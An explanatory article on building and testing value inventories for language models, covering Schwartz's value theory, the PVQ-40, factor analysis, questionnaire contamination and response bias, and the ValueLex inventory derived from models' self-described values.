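# Value inventories built from language models' own text

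## What a value inventory is and how one is made

A value inventory is a list of values, usually grouped into a few dimensions, together with a way of scoring someone on them. Psychologists have used these inventories for decades to compare people and countries, and to explain choices such as how people vote or what they study. More recently, researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models, the programs behind chatbots. Most of this work borrows its list of values from human psychology, but a smaller line of research starts from text that the models write. Researchers collect the values that models name or express, group them, and treat the groups as the models' own dimensions. This procedure is older than language models, and many of its weaknesses also appear when the respondents are people.

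The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003), lists six features of values on which most theorists agree. Values are beliefs linked to feelings. They concern desirable goals. They apply across situations. Honesty, for example, matters at work, in sport and among strangers, whereas a norm or an attitude usually concerns a particular action or object. People use values as standards for judging actions, policies and each other. People also rank their values, and the ranking guides what they do, because almost any act serves some values and conflicts with others. Going to church, for example, may express tradition and conformity but mean giving up some pleasure and excitement.

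Researchers who study language models often use the word "value" more loosely, for any normative consideration visible in a model's answer. "Timeliness" and "accuracy" then count as values alongside "justice". A list of model values and a list of human values may therefore differ partly because their compilers defined "value" differently.

### Schwartz's ten values and their circle

Studies of language models use Schwartz's inventory more often than any other. It has ten basic values, shown here in their order around a circle, so universalism in the last row is also next to self-direction in the first.

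| Value | Goal | Some words that mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | creativity, freedom, curious |
| Stimulation | Novelty and challenge | daring, a varied life |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | pleasure, enjoying life |
| Achievement | Success through shown competence | capable, ambitious, successful |
| Power | Status and control over people or resources | authority, wealth |
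| Security | Safety and stability, personal and social | family security, social order |
| Conformity | Holding back acts that upset others or break norms | politeness, obedient |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | devout, humble |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | helpful, honest, loyal |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and nature | equality, social justice |

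Schwartz derived his ten values from three requirements that every society has to meet: individuals' biological needs, coordination between people, and the survival of groups. Conformity, for example, follows from the second and third, since interactions and groups both break down if nobody restrains their impulses.

Compatible values sit next to each other on the circle, and conflicting values sit opposite each other. Pursuing personal success often leaves less time for people who need help, so achievement is opposite benevolence. It may well also bring authority, so achievement is next to power. More broadly, self-enhancement (power, achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence), and openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity, tradition). Hedonism shares something with both openness to change and self-enhancement.

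This structure implies that an attitude's correlations with the values should decrease steadily in both directions around the circle from the value it correlates with most strongly. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, gives an example from the European Social Survey, which asked more than 35,000 people whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. As he had expected, people who valued hedonism and universalism tended to agree, while those who valued conformity and tradition tended to disagree.

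Schwartz concedes that nobody can definitively settle whether ten values are enough, but he did look for gaps. Researchers in 18 countries added values that they thought his survey had missed, and in the analysis each addition fit the existing value to which he had assigned it. This is decent evidence that the list covers what people in those countries care about. The case for model-specific inventories begins with the fact that this evidence doesn't extend to language models.

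Schwartz's count of ten values is less fixed than their circular order. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021), Schwartz describes the circle as a continuum that researchers may divide into as many or as few pieces as they find useful, and his own refined theory divides it into 19. In *The number of distinct basic values and their structure assessed by PVQ-40* (2012), Schwartz and Cieciuch recovered the circle from 10,439 respondents in Poland, though benevolence and universalism swapped positions. So when a study of language models reports three or five dimensions, the count alone does not show that models differ from people.

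### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

The most relevant questionnaire here, the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40), measures values indirectly. Each item describes a person in one or two sentences, and respondents judge how similar that person is to them. One portrait, in paraphrase, describes someone who cares about having new ideas and prefers to do things in an original way. Respondents who see themselves as similar to this person score higher on self-direction. *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* (Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz, 2013) prints all forty portraits, three to six for each value, and the six possible answers, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all".

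Scoring takes two steps. The researcher first converts the answers to numbers, from 1 for no likeness to 6 for the closest, and averages the items for each value. Self-direction has four items, so a respondent who answers 6, 5, 5 and 4 scores 5.0. The researcher then corrects for how the respondent uses the scale, since some people find nearly every portrait similar to themselves and others hardly any. A simple correction, called centring, subtracts the respondent's average over all forty items. If that average is 4.2, the centred score for self-direction is 0.8. Schwartz considers some such correction essential because, in his theory, trade-offs between values guide behaviour, and a person who rates everything highly reveals none.

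### Starting from the dictionary

Schwartz wrote items to fit a theory, but other psychologists start from the words in a language. They rely on the lexical hypothesis that the important differences among people in a population end up as words in its language, so a thorough enough search of the vocabulary should find them all. Psychologists applied this idea to personality traits early in the twentieth century, and later to values in several countries, including Estonia and Romania.

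Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, who adapt the method to language models, describe its usual course with people in four steps:

1. Compile words that name values, mostly from dictionaries and thesauruses.
2. Remove synonyms, ambiguous words and words that few people use or understand.
3. Have people rate how important each remaining value is to them, or have acquaintances rate them.
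4. Find, by statistics, which values rise and fall together across the people rated. Each such group becomes a dimension.

The two approaches have different weaknesses. A theorist can overlook whatever the theory has no place for, as Ye and colleagues complain. But Schwartz's theory committed him to a particular circle before he saw the data, so the data could have contradicted him. With the lexical method, researchers make no such prediction. They take whatever groups emerge and name each one after looking at it. The results also depend heavily on the cutting in step 2, which takes a good deal of judgment.

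In *Beyond Human Norms*, Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) used the lexical hypothesis to build ValueLex, an inventory made from words that models give for their own values. They point out that Schwartz did not rely on this hypothesis, but they adopt it for models, arguing that models get whatever beliefs and preferences they have from text. That is a reasonable motive for trying the method, although it leaves open whether the words a model produces correspond to anything that steers its other answers.

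### How ratings become dimensions

Step 4 produces the dimensions. In a small invented example, five people rate the importance of four values from 1 to 6. The bottom two rows give the result of the analysis.

| | Accuracy | Efficiency | Kindness | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Chloe | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Dev | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Eva | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
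| *Loading on component 1* | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| *Loading on component 2* | 0 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

People who rate accuracy highly also tend to rate efficiency highly, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two ratings. Ratings of kindness and patience correlate at 0.78. The correlations between a value in one pair and a value in the other are close to zero, at either 0.07 or −0.07.

Principal component analysis turns this pattern into dimensions. It puts all the values on a common scale, then finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of the values that varies most between respondents. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In the table, the first component accounts for 47.5% of the variation and the second for 44.4%, so two numbers per person preserve most of the variation in the four ratings. A loading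 is the correlation between a value and a component. It runs from -1 to 1, and a negative loading means the value falls as the component rises. Real data are less tidy, and researchers usually rotate the components until each value loads mainly on one of them.

Factor analysis is a close relative that begins from a model of where the ratings come from. It treats each rating *x* as the product of a few hidden factors plus something peculiar to that value:

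*x* = λ₁*f*₁ + λ₂*f*₂ + … + *e*

Here the *f*s are the respondent's scores on the hidden factors, the λs are the loadings, and *e* is the part the factors don't explain. In exploratory factor analysis, any value may load on any factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides in advance which values belong to which factor and checks how well that arrangement reproduces the observed correlations.

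Both techniques produce only loadings, so the names have to be chosen separately. "Competence" is a natural name for the first pair in the table and "warmth" for the second, though "diligence" would fit the first pair about as well.

A further number, Cronbach's alpha, measures how well the values in a group hang together. For *k* values,

α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the separate variances / variance of the summed score)

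If the values are unrelated, the variance of the sum equals the sum of the variances, and alpha is zero. If they rise and fall together, the summed score varies much more and alpha approaches 1. Accuracy and efficiency each have a variance of 2.5 and their sum has a variance of 9.5, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 5/9.5), or 0.95. Kindness and patience have an alpha of 0.88. All four values together have an alpha of 0.60, below the 0.7 that Ye and colleagues cite as the standard threshold.

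A high alpha is not always desirable. By Schwartz's own figures, the alphas for the ten values of the PVQ-40 average 0.64 and range from 0.47 to 0.75. The portraits for each value deliberately cover different sides of it, which makes them less consistent with each other. Saris and colleagues point out that one of the three portraits for power describes a person who wants to be rich, while the other two describe people who want to be in charge, and wealth could as easily be a sign of achievement. From two samples of students, they concluded that the forty items measure some 15 narrower values more cleanly than they measure ten. A researcher can raise a dimension's alpha by discarding every value that fits badly, but the dimension will then cover less.

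### Why it matters who answers

The dimensions in the table describe differences among Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eva, and a different group would have produced different dimensions. If Finn, who rates all four values 2, and Gia, who rates them all 1, replaced Dev and Eva while the other three people's ratings stayed the same, the correlation between accuracy and kindness would rise from 0.07 to 0.77. The same four values would then form one dimension instead of two, with a single component accounting for 82% of the variation and every value loading on it at 0.88 or more.

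That one dimension is mostly a habit of answering high or low. Borg and Bardi find the same thing in real value surveys, where respondents' average ratings correspond to the first principal component. Centring removes this habit from the scores, but it also makes each person's scores add up to zero, so a high score on one value forces a low score somewhere else. In the original table, centring moves the correlation between accuracy and kindness from 0.07 to -0.71, turning two unrelated dimensions into opposite ends of one. Centring can therefore produce some of the conflict between values that a study reports. It does not account for Schwartz's circle, which Borg and Bardi also recover from uncentred ratings with a different technique, but its effect is worth checking in any study that reports opposed dimensions.

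The method also misses any value that all respondents rate the same, because it finds dimensions from differences between their ratings. If all five people had rated honesty 6, honesty would not correlate with any other value or load on any dimension, however much it mattered to them.

The language models questioned for an inventory often differ most in their training. A pretrained model has learned only to continue text. Developers turn it into a post-trained model by training it further, on examples of instructions with good answers and usually on judgments of which answers people prefer, until it behaves as an assistant. Biedma and colleagues print answers from both kinds. When they gave the pretrained model LLaMA 2 a sentence beginning with "I" to complete, it produced a question about upgrading computer memory. An earlier pretrained LLaMA, told to list its values, gave family, happiness,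 money, health and faith, among others. Tulu 2, a post-trained model, answered the same request with confidentiality, competence, integrity, objectivity and respect.

The dimensions also differed. Biedma and colleagues found three in their main set of models and four when they used only pretrained models, and those four resembled the opposite poles of Schwartz's circle. They conclude that pretrained models absorb more human values from their training text. A more modest reading is that a model that only continues text will follow "list your values" with the kind of list found on people's web pages, which may describe those pages better than it describes the model.

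### Three meanings of "model-native"

An inventory might deserve the label "model-native" for any of three reasons. Its value words may come from text that models wrote, rather than from a dictionary or Schwartz's theory of values. Its dimensions may come from differences among models, which requires scoring many models and seeing which values vary together. Or its test items may be written for models, covering users and instructions where the PVQ-40 covers parents, money and staying healthy.

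A study can do any one of these without the others. One team might ask fifty models to name their values, then group the models' words by their similarity of meaning in English. "Kindness" would then be grouped with "empathy" even if the models that valued kindness placed little value on empathy. Another team might give the PVQ-40 to fifty models and run a factor analysis on the answers. The resulting dimensions would reflect differences among models, but every item was written for people. A third team might write several hundred dilemmas for an AI assistant and score the responses on Schwartz's ten values, so that only the items are new. New items are also useful because the PVQ-40's forty portraits have been public for years, and a model may have memorized them.

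## Memorized questionnaires and what free text does to the problem

A model that saw the PVQ-40 and its scoring instructions in training may answer by repeating the profile that published studies report. Its score would then be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary requests. Researchers worried about this for several years before anyone systematically measured how much of the questionnaires models had memorized.

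### Five tests of memory

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models from six families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, on four questionnaires: the PVQ-40; the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI-44), which measures personality; the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers concerns such as fairness and loyalty; and the Short Dark Triad, which measures traits such as narcissism. The results below are averages over all four, and the baseline is roughly what a model could score without remembering anything.

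| Test | What the model receives | Average | GPT-5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall an item's wording | Questionnaire's name, item's number | Similarity 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Fill in a hidden keyword | Item with one word missing | 39% correct | 79% | 16–41%, by questionnaire |
| Match an item to its dimension | Item, list of dimensions | F1 score 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.2 for five dimensions |
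| Give the points for each answer | Item, dimension, possible answers | Error 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 (five answers), 1.94 (six) |
| Hit a target score | Item, dimension, answers, target | Error 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 (five answers), 2.17 (six) |

The F1 score combines the share of a dimension's items that the model finds with the share of the items it assigns to that dimension that belong there. A perfect score is 1. The last two tests report the average distance in points between the model's response and the right one, so lower is better.

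Reverse-scored items make these last two tests harder. One item in the Big Five Inventory, for example, concerns whether the respondent is reserved. It belongs to extraversion, and reserved people are low on extraversion, so strong disagreement earns five points and strong agreement earns one. A model that overlooks the reversal will assign the points in the wrong order:

| Answer | Correct points | Model's points | Error |
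|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree strongly | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Disagree a little | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Agree a little | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Agree strongly | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The average error on this item is 12/5, or 2.4, which is worse than the 1.6 expected from guessing. The BFI-44 reverses 16 of its 44 items, so a model that scored everything else correctly but never reversed an item would have an average error of 2.4 × 16/44, or 0.87. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had exactly this average error. On the PVQ-40, which has no reverse-scored items, the same model made no errors.

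The target test uses the same scoring in reverse. If the target is five points for extraversion, the model should strongly disagree that it is reserved. If it strongly agrees, its answer is four points off. The researchers tried the lowest, middle and highest target for each item and averaged the errors.

### How much the models remember

The recall test provides less evidence of memorization than the paper's general description of strong contamination suggests. The researchers scored it by converting each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then comparing the model's version with the real item. They also compared each item with a plain definition of the trait or value it measures, which gave the baseline of 0.32. So a typical model's attempt to recall an item was about as close to the original as the definition was. For the PVQ-40, the attempts scored slightly lower than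 the definitions, at 0.37 against 0.41.

GPT-5 did much better. Another model rated how similar GPT-5's versions of the items were to the originals, and the ratings averaged 5.7 out of 6 for the BFI-44 but only 2.8 for the PVQ-40. However, GPT-5 had to recall the items by number, and a model that knew all forty PVQ-40 portraits but not their order would fail this test. In a task where numbering didn't matter, GPT-5 filled in 88% of the missing keywords in the PVQ-40.

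Han and colleagues removed refusals before averaging, which makes their results harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about 97% of requests for items from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, but the few answers it gave were nearly word for word, with a similarity of 0.95. A model may therefore have memorized much text that it usually won't reproduce.

The keyword test has a weak baseline. Nobody knows how an uncontaminated model would perform, so the researchers used the score at the 10th percentile of the 21 models they tested. About nine models in ten will beat that baseline whatever they have memorized. A model can also guess many of the keywords from context. Models filled in 57% of keywords in the PVQ-40 but only 34% in the BFI-44, perhaps because the PVQ-40's portraits are longer and often express the same idea twice. GPT-5 and the two Claude models each recovered at least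 80% of the PVQ-40's keywords exactly. Scores that high are harder to explain by guessing, although stronger models are presumably better at guessing too.

The 0.94 for matching items to dimensions may reflect comprehension alone, not memory. Someone who had never seen a personality test would still put "is talkative" under extraversion if given the five dimensions. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, matched items to definitions with a small program that only compares the meanings of sentences, and it chose the right trait or value for 77% to 81% of them. The scoring tests have the same weakness, because the prompts tell models to reverse the points where necessary. The PVQ-40 has no items to reverse, so a model only has to work out that greater likeness earns more points.

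None of the five tests shows that exposure changes a model's ordinary answers. The target test comes closest, but it shows only that models can steer their scores when researchers tell them which score to produce. Han and colleagues leave the effect of exposure on actual results to future work.

One way to look for an effect is to reword an item without changing what it measures. Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items of the PVQ-40 and BFI-44 to make it less obvious what each one measured. "Is talkative", for example, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say. They measured how consistently eight models answered, using the share of variation in the answers that depends on which value or trait an item belongs to. For the PVQ-40, this share fell from 53% to 43%, where random labels would give 23%, but only five of the eight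 models showed a fall. For the BFI-44, the share fell from 49% to 24%, and all eight models showed a fall.

The models could not have memorized the new wording, so memory for wording cannot explain the consistency that remained after the items were rewritten. For the PVQ-40, most of the consistency remained. The loss is harder to interpret because rewriting an item removes both its familiar wording and its obvious cues, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

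### Response bias without any memory

A model can also get a misleading score on a questionnaire it has never seen if it tends to agree with everything or to choose high numbers. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured this response bias in 56 post-trained models and compared them with 20,993 people who took the same 300-item personality test. About half the test's items are reverse-scored, which lets researchers separate the bias from the trait.

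They treat respondent *i*'s answer to item *j* as

*x*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *k*ⱼ(θᵢ − *m*) + *b*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, θᵢ is the respondent's trait, *b*ᵢ is the response bias and *e*ᵢⱼ is noise. The sign *k*ⱼ is +1 for a normal item and −1 for a reverse-scored one. An anxious person will therefore agree more with "I worry about things" and less with "I keep my cool". Someone who tends to agree with any statement will agree more with both.

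The estimated trait is the midpoint of the scale plus half the difference between a respondent's average answers to the normal and reversed items. The bias is half the sum of those averages, minus the midpoint. Suppose a person averages 4.2 on the normal items for neuroticism and 1.8 on the reversed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. The estimated trait is 3 + (4.2 − 1.8)/2, or 4.2, and the bias is zero. A model that averages 4.2 and 3.8 has an estimated trait of 3.2 and a bias of 1.0. The two would have looked equally neurotic on the normal items alone.

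Across many respondents, the correlation between the two averages shows whether trait or bias varies more. Among people it was strongly negative for all five personality traits, from −0.69 to −0.82. Among models it was strongly positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. If trait and bias are independent, the share of the variation due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation. For neuroticism, this gives 84% in models (ρ = 0.68) and 9% in people (ρ = −0.82). Across the five traits, bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% between people.

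These percentages describe differences between models, so they don't mean that 84% of any one model's answer is bias. If training had given every model nearly the same level of a trait, bias would account for most of the differences between them, however strong the trait was. Meyer and colleagues find that the models' traits vary little, but the models cluster near the middle of the scale. Training that made them all calm and agreeable would have put them nearer the ends.

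Five models gave the same answer to all 300 items, but leaving them out did not change the sign of any correlation. Among the 46 open models, bias fell only slightly as size increased. The ten proprietary models showed less bias, though generally still more than the average person.

Memorization and response bias can have opposite effects on a model's answers. A model can agree with every item without knowing the questionnaire, whereas full knowledge of the scoring could let it answer with perfect coherence. Meyer and colleagues found larger biases on tests of risk-taking than on the personality test. They suggest that training data may contain more about personality tests and how people answer them. If so, exposure to a questionnaire may make a model's answers look more like a person's, which would make contamination harder to notice.

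The PVQ-40 has no reversed portraits, so researchers cannot use this method to separate trait from bias. Without reversed items, *b*ᵢ adds the same amount to every answer, so centring removes it from the scores, but it would still inflate an alpha calculated from the uncentred answers. Across 29 scales and tasks, Meyer and colleagues found that models' answers looked more consistent the fewer reversed items a scale had, with a correlation of −0.95. On scales with almost no reversed items, alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced scales, the average correlation between items fell to about zero. The study covers only personality and risk-taking, so the size of the effect on value questionnaires is unknown. Still, a high alpha from models on a questionnaire with no reversed items is poor evidence of a value.

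Their method also doesn't correct for a model's bias toward answers that make it look good. A model with this bias will agree that it is kind and disagree that it is cruel, which raises its scores on normal items and lowers them on reversed ones. The equation therefore includes the bias in its estimate of the trait.

### New items for the same ten values

One response to these problems is to keep the human values and write new items. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, studied tests of sexism, racism and morality. They recommend tests that resemble models' real tasks but are still based on a theory, so that they cover everything they are meant to measure.

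In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind for Schwartz's values. They collected 104 real questions that people had asked chatbots, other Reddit users or an advice column. In one, a step-parent asks whether it was wrong to make a seven-year-old finish a level of a video game. GPT-4o then wrote five different answers to each question, giving 520 question-answer pairs.

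To find out which values the answers reflected, the researchers asked 681 people how similar the answers were to their own thoughts, with about 46 people rating each one. The same people filled in a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. An answer became an item for tradition, for example, if people who scored higher on tradition tended to rate it as more similar to their own thoughts, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

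They avoided the simpler method of asking people which value an answer expresses because it had performed badly in a pilot. They sampled texts from two older value-labeled collections and had people rate them in the same way. Only 5% of the labels in one collection and 10% in the other agreed with the values of the people who identified with the texts. A text that seems to express a value may therefore not appeal much to people who hold it. This matters for free-text inventories too, since most of them depend on a person or program reading values into a text.

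Some of the new labels are probably due to chance. With 46 raters, about 4% of correlations between unrelated quantities will be stronger than 0.3, whether positive or negative. Song and colleagues calculated 5,200 correlations, one for each answer and value, so chance alone would produce about 220 that strong. They found 549, and the criterion they give does not adjust for the number of tests, so as many as two labels in five could be wrong. The rest do seem to carry information. When the researchers derived labels from four-fifths of the raters, the remaining fifth identified more with answers whose labels matched their own values.

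Han, Choi and colleagues then asked 44 models to rate how similar each answer was to their own thoughts, on the same six-point scale. After centring, most models scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction, and low on power, achievement and tradition. Alpha ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. But every item they kept correlates positively with its value, so none is reversed, and a model that rated every answer as similar to its thoughts would raise alpha even if it held none of the values. The researchers reversed the order of the options in half their prompts, which deals with a preference for the first or last option but not with a tendency to choose "like me" wherever it appears.

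Song and colleagues kept the Value Portrait items but dropped the rating scale. For each of eight open models, they calculated how probable the model made each ready-written answer as a reply to the question. A value's score was the average log-probability of the answers with that label. They then compared the models' rankings of the ten values under different tests:

| Tests compared | Average rank correlation |
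|---|---|
| 40-item and 21-item versions of Schwartz's questionnaire | 0.74 |
| 40-item version and probabilities | 0.31 |
| 21-item version and probabilities | 0.28 |

Answers with the same label also had probabilities no more similar than those of answers grouped at random. Models may have no stable values of this kind, or the probability of a whole paragraph may depend so much on its length and phrasing that it hides a modest preference for its content. When the researchers corrected for length, the two versions of the questionnaire still agreed with each other more than with the probabilities. But GPT-4o wrote the answers, and a model might express the same value in its own words.

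The purpose of Value Portrait's items is harder for models to identify than that of the PVQ-40's. When asked whether an item measures a particular value or trait, models had an average F1 score of 0.09 for Value Portrait and 0.69 for the PVQ-40. But the Value Portrait dataset is public, so newer models may already have trained on it.

### What free text takes away

Questionnaires written for models fit a model's work better than those written for humans, but they also become public, and models can then memorize them. Free text, whether a list of the model's values or advice to a user, offers another way to address these problems.

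Free text prevents item recall because the model isn't shown a published item. But if a researcher turns an item such as "it is important to her to be rich" into an open question about whether to be rich, the model may still recognize the questionnaire and answer accordingly. This is much less likely with questions from real users.

Free text also removes the fixed scoring key. On the PVQ-40, a model can identify which answer will produce a high score for benevolence. In free text, no answer has a set number of points when the model writes it. But the text must be scored later, often by another language model whose training data included material on Schwartz's values. Knowledge of the theory then affects the results through the scorer, regardless of what the first model learned.

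Without answer options, a model cannot favour one end of a scale, so the *b*ᵢ in Meyer and colleagues' equation does not apply. Free text can bias scores in other ways, however, most obviously through length. Suppose one model usually writes three sentences and mentions two values, while another writes a page and mentions twelve. If researchers count mentions, the second model will score higher on nearly everything. Across many such models, scores on all the values will rise and fall together, as they do when some respondents rate everything highly, and the largest component will measure how much each model writes. Counting each value as a share of all the values a model mentions removes this effect but, like centring, can make unrelated values look opposed.

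### What a model still knows

Collecting free text doesn't remove what a model learned about values in training. A model trained on Schwartz's work can list his ten values without being shown a questionnaire item. If researchers ask fifty models for their values and the answers form a circle like his, the circle may reflect how the models' values are organized, or the models may be reproducing a psychology textbook. A set of dimensions that appears in no textbook is less open to this objection, so a free-text study that confirms a human theory should persuade us less than one that departs from it.

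Models can also imitate how different kinds of people answer value questionnaires. Song and colleagues told seven models to respond as members of particular groups, such as older people or people on the political left. On the PVQ-40, the models' scores shifted in roughly the same direction as the real groups' differences, with an average similarity of 0.60 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When the researchers used the probabilities of the Value Portrait answers instead, the similarity was −0.03. So a model can produce a convincing profile for a type of person without becoming more likely to write what that type of person would agree with. The same may be true of "a helpful AI assistant", which is also a type with a familiar profile.

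Meyer and colleagues point to published documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe the values and character they intend their models to have. A model asked to name its own values could repeat these documents just as it might repeat a questionnaire item. A list of values that differs from Schwartz's doesn't rule this out, because anyone reading these documents would expect a list headed by accuracy, safety and helpfulness.

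How far this affects a free-text study depends mainly on the prompt. Removing the answer options does not hide the purpose of the question:

| Method | Published items | Fixed answers | Can the model tell what the test measures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ-40 | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Rating the Value Portrait answers | Since 2025 | Yes | Rarely |
| Asking a model to list its values | No | No | Yes |
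| Finding values in replies to ordinary requests | No | No | Rarely |

Asking for a list is worse in this respect than using the PVQ-40, because the model at least has to infer which value each PVQ-40 portrait measures.

Post-training seems to make models more responsive to such cues. Song and colleagues compared four pretrained models with their post-trained versions. On the original PVQ-40 items, the share of variation that depended on which value an item measured rose in all four pairs, from an average of 42% to 61%. On the rewritten items, which have weaker cues, the average stayed at about 45%. Four pairs are too few to settle the matter, but this pattern would be expected if post-training teaches models which values to endorse when a question clearly concerns one.

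Not everything a model learns in post-training is contamination. If developers train a model to be honest and it then names honesty as a value, the answer may well be true because of that training. But training a model only to talk about honesty would produce the same answer. Song and colleagues' comparison suggests that a model's professed values can differ from its actual ones. Post-training raised models' questionnaire scores for prosocial values and traits in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the corresponding scores based on which answers the models were likely to write rose in seven and fell in five.

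## Asking models to name their values

The simplest way to find out which words a model uses for its own values is to ask it. Biedma and colleagues did this to build ValueLex, published in April 2024. They grouped the words that models gave into dimensions, then scored the models on those dimensions by having them finish sentences. An example in their paper shows why they thought models needed their own list of values. When asked whether sanctity is important to it, a model replies that it has no inherent sacredness, but that accuracy, objectivity and respect matter to it.

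### Collecting the words

The study covered 32 models. Seven were pretrained and 25 were post-trained, including GPT-4, three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, four Mistral models and the chat versions of LLaMA 2. To make the respondents more diverse, the researchers ran each model under several sampling settings and counted each combination as a separate respondent, which gave them 525 respondents, or about 16 per model.

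Sampling settings control how a model's next word is chosen. At each step the model gives every possible word a probability, and the software draws one at random. One setting, the temperature *T*, makes likely words more or less dominant: the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. Another, called top-p, removes unlikely words by keeping only the smallest set of likely ones whose probabilities reach a chosen total. In this invented example, a model is about to name a value and has three candidates:

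| Settings | Accuracy | Honesty | Courage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.7 | 67% | 33% | 0% |

The paper's example respondents include GPT-3.5 Turbo with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, and Mistral Tiny with a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.7.

Biedma and colleagues used 15 prompts that ask for roughly the same thing. The plainest ask for words that describe the model's values, and one asks which words would describe its values if it had any. But eight remind the model that it is a language model, and four more ask about its responses or its "operational framework". Only three don't mention its job. A nurse asked which values guide her as a nurse will probably mention competence and confidentiality before family, even if family matters more to her. The prompts may have similarly led models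 to name professional values. Comparing answers to the three neutral prompts with answers to the other 12 would show how much the wording mattered, but the researchers report no such comparison.

The researchers ran each prompt several times under each setting, then used matching rules and GPT-4 to pick out the value words. This produced 43,884 words, which they reduced to 197 distinct terms.

### From words to dimensions

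Unlike the lexical studies described earlier, ValueLex has no ratings, because the models only listed words. The researchers instead looked at which words tend to appear in the same answers. Suppose five respondents answer as follows:

| Answer | Values named |
|---|---|
| 1 | accuracy, efficiency, honesty |
| 2 | accuracy, efficiency, honesty |
| 3 | accuracy, kindness, honesty |
| 4 | kindness, empathy, honesty |
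| 5 | kindness, empathy, honesty |

A researcher could count the answers in which two words appear together. Or they could give each word a 1 in every answer that contains it and a 0 in every answer that doesn't, then calculate correlations as they would for ratings. The results differ:

| Pair of words | Answers with both | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, efficiency | 2 | 0.67 |
| Kindness, empathy | 2 | 0.67 |
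| Accuracy, kindness | 1 | −0.67 |
| Efficiency, empathy | 0 | −0.67 |
| Accuracy, empathy | 0 | −1 |
| Efficiency, kindness | 0 | −1 |
| Honesty, accuracy | 3 | undefined |

Counting how often words appear together groups accuracy with efficiency and kindness with empathy, and links honesty to all four. Honesty drops out of the correlations because it appears in every answer and so doesn't vary. The other four words form a single dimension that accounts for 83% of their variation, with accuracy and efficiency at one end and kindness and empathy at the other. Some of this opposition comes from the length of the answers. When an answer has room for only three words, including accuracy leaves less room for kindness, however much the model values kindness.

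It isn't clear what calculation produced ValueLex. Biedma and colleagues describe an exploratory factor analysis based on co-occurrence. They chose the number of dimensions from the eigenvalues, which measure how much variation each factor accounts for, but they report neither the eigenvalues nor the loadings. Ye and colleagues, who later reanalysed the data, describe the measure as a normalized frequency of co-occurrence, which is closer to counting. This matters because Biedma and colleagues report that their dimensions, unlike Schwartz's values, do not inherently conflict. Frequencies can't be negative, so if Biedma and colleagues used them, the strongest sign of conflict they could have found was two words that never appeared together.

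Both calculations also handle synonyms badly. A model that has just written "fairness" may leave out "impartiality" to avoid repeating itself, and the two words will then look unrelated. ValueLex therefore has a further step that groups words by meaning, using a technique called K-means clustering:

1. Convert each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings.
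2. Choose the number of groups and a starting centre for each.
3. Assign every word to the nearest centre.
4. Move each centre to the average of its words, and repeat from step 3 until the groups stop changing.

GPT-4 then named each group. The researchers used it to avoid their own subjective biases, but GPT-4 was hardly neutral, since it was one of the respondents, had helped to pick out the words, and later scored the completed sentences.

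### Competence, Character and Integrity

The procedure gave three dimensions, each with two subdimensions:

| Dimension | Subdimension | Example words |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Self-Competent | accuracy, improvement, completeness, knowledge |
| | User-Oriented | helpful, factual, cooperativeness, informative |
| Character | Social | friendliness, empathetic |
| | Idealistic | altruism, patriotism, environmentalism, freedom |
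| Integrity | Professional | confidentiality, explainability, accessibility |
| | Ethical | unbiased, justice |

Biedma and colleagues regard this as a structured value system that differs from the human one. Most of the words are familiar, but "explainability" and "factual" would be unlikely to feature prominently in an inventory of human values.

The boundaries between groups in the table look uncertain, since "accuracy" is under Self-Competent and "factual" is under User-Oriented, although a factual answer and an accurate one are nearly the same. The paper's examples also include both "empathy" and "empathetic", so the 197 terms represent fewer than 197 values. Lexical studies with people usually remove such duplicates before anyone rates the words.

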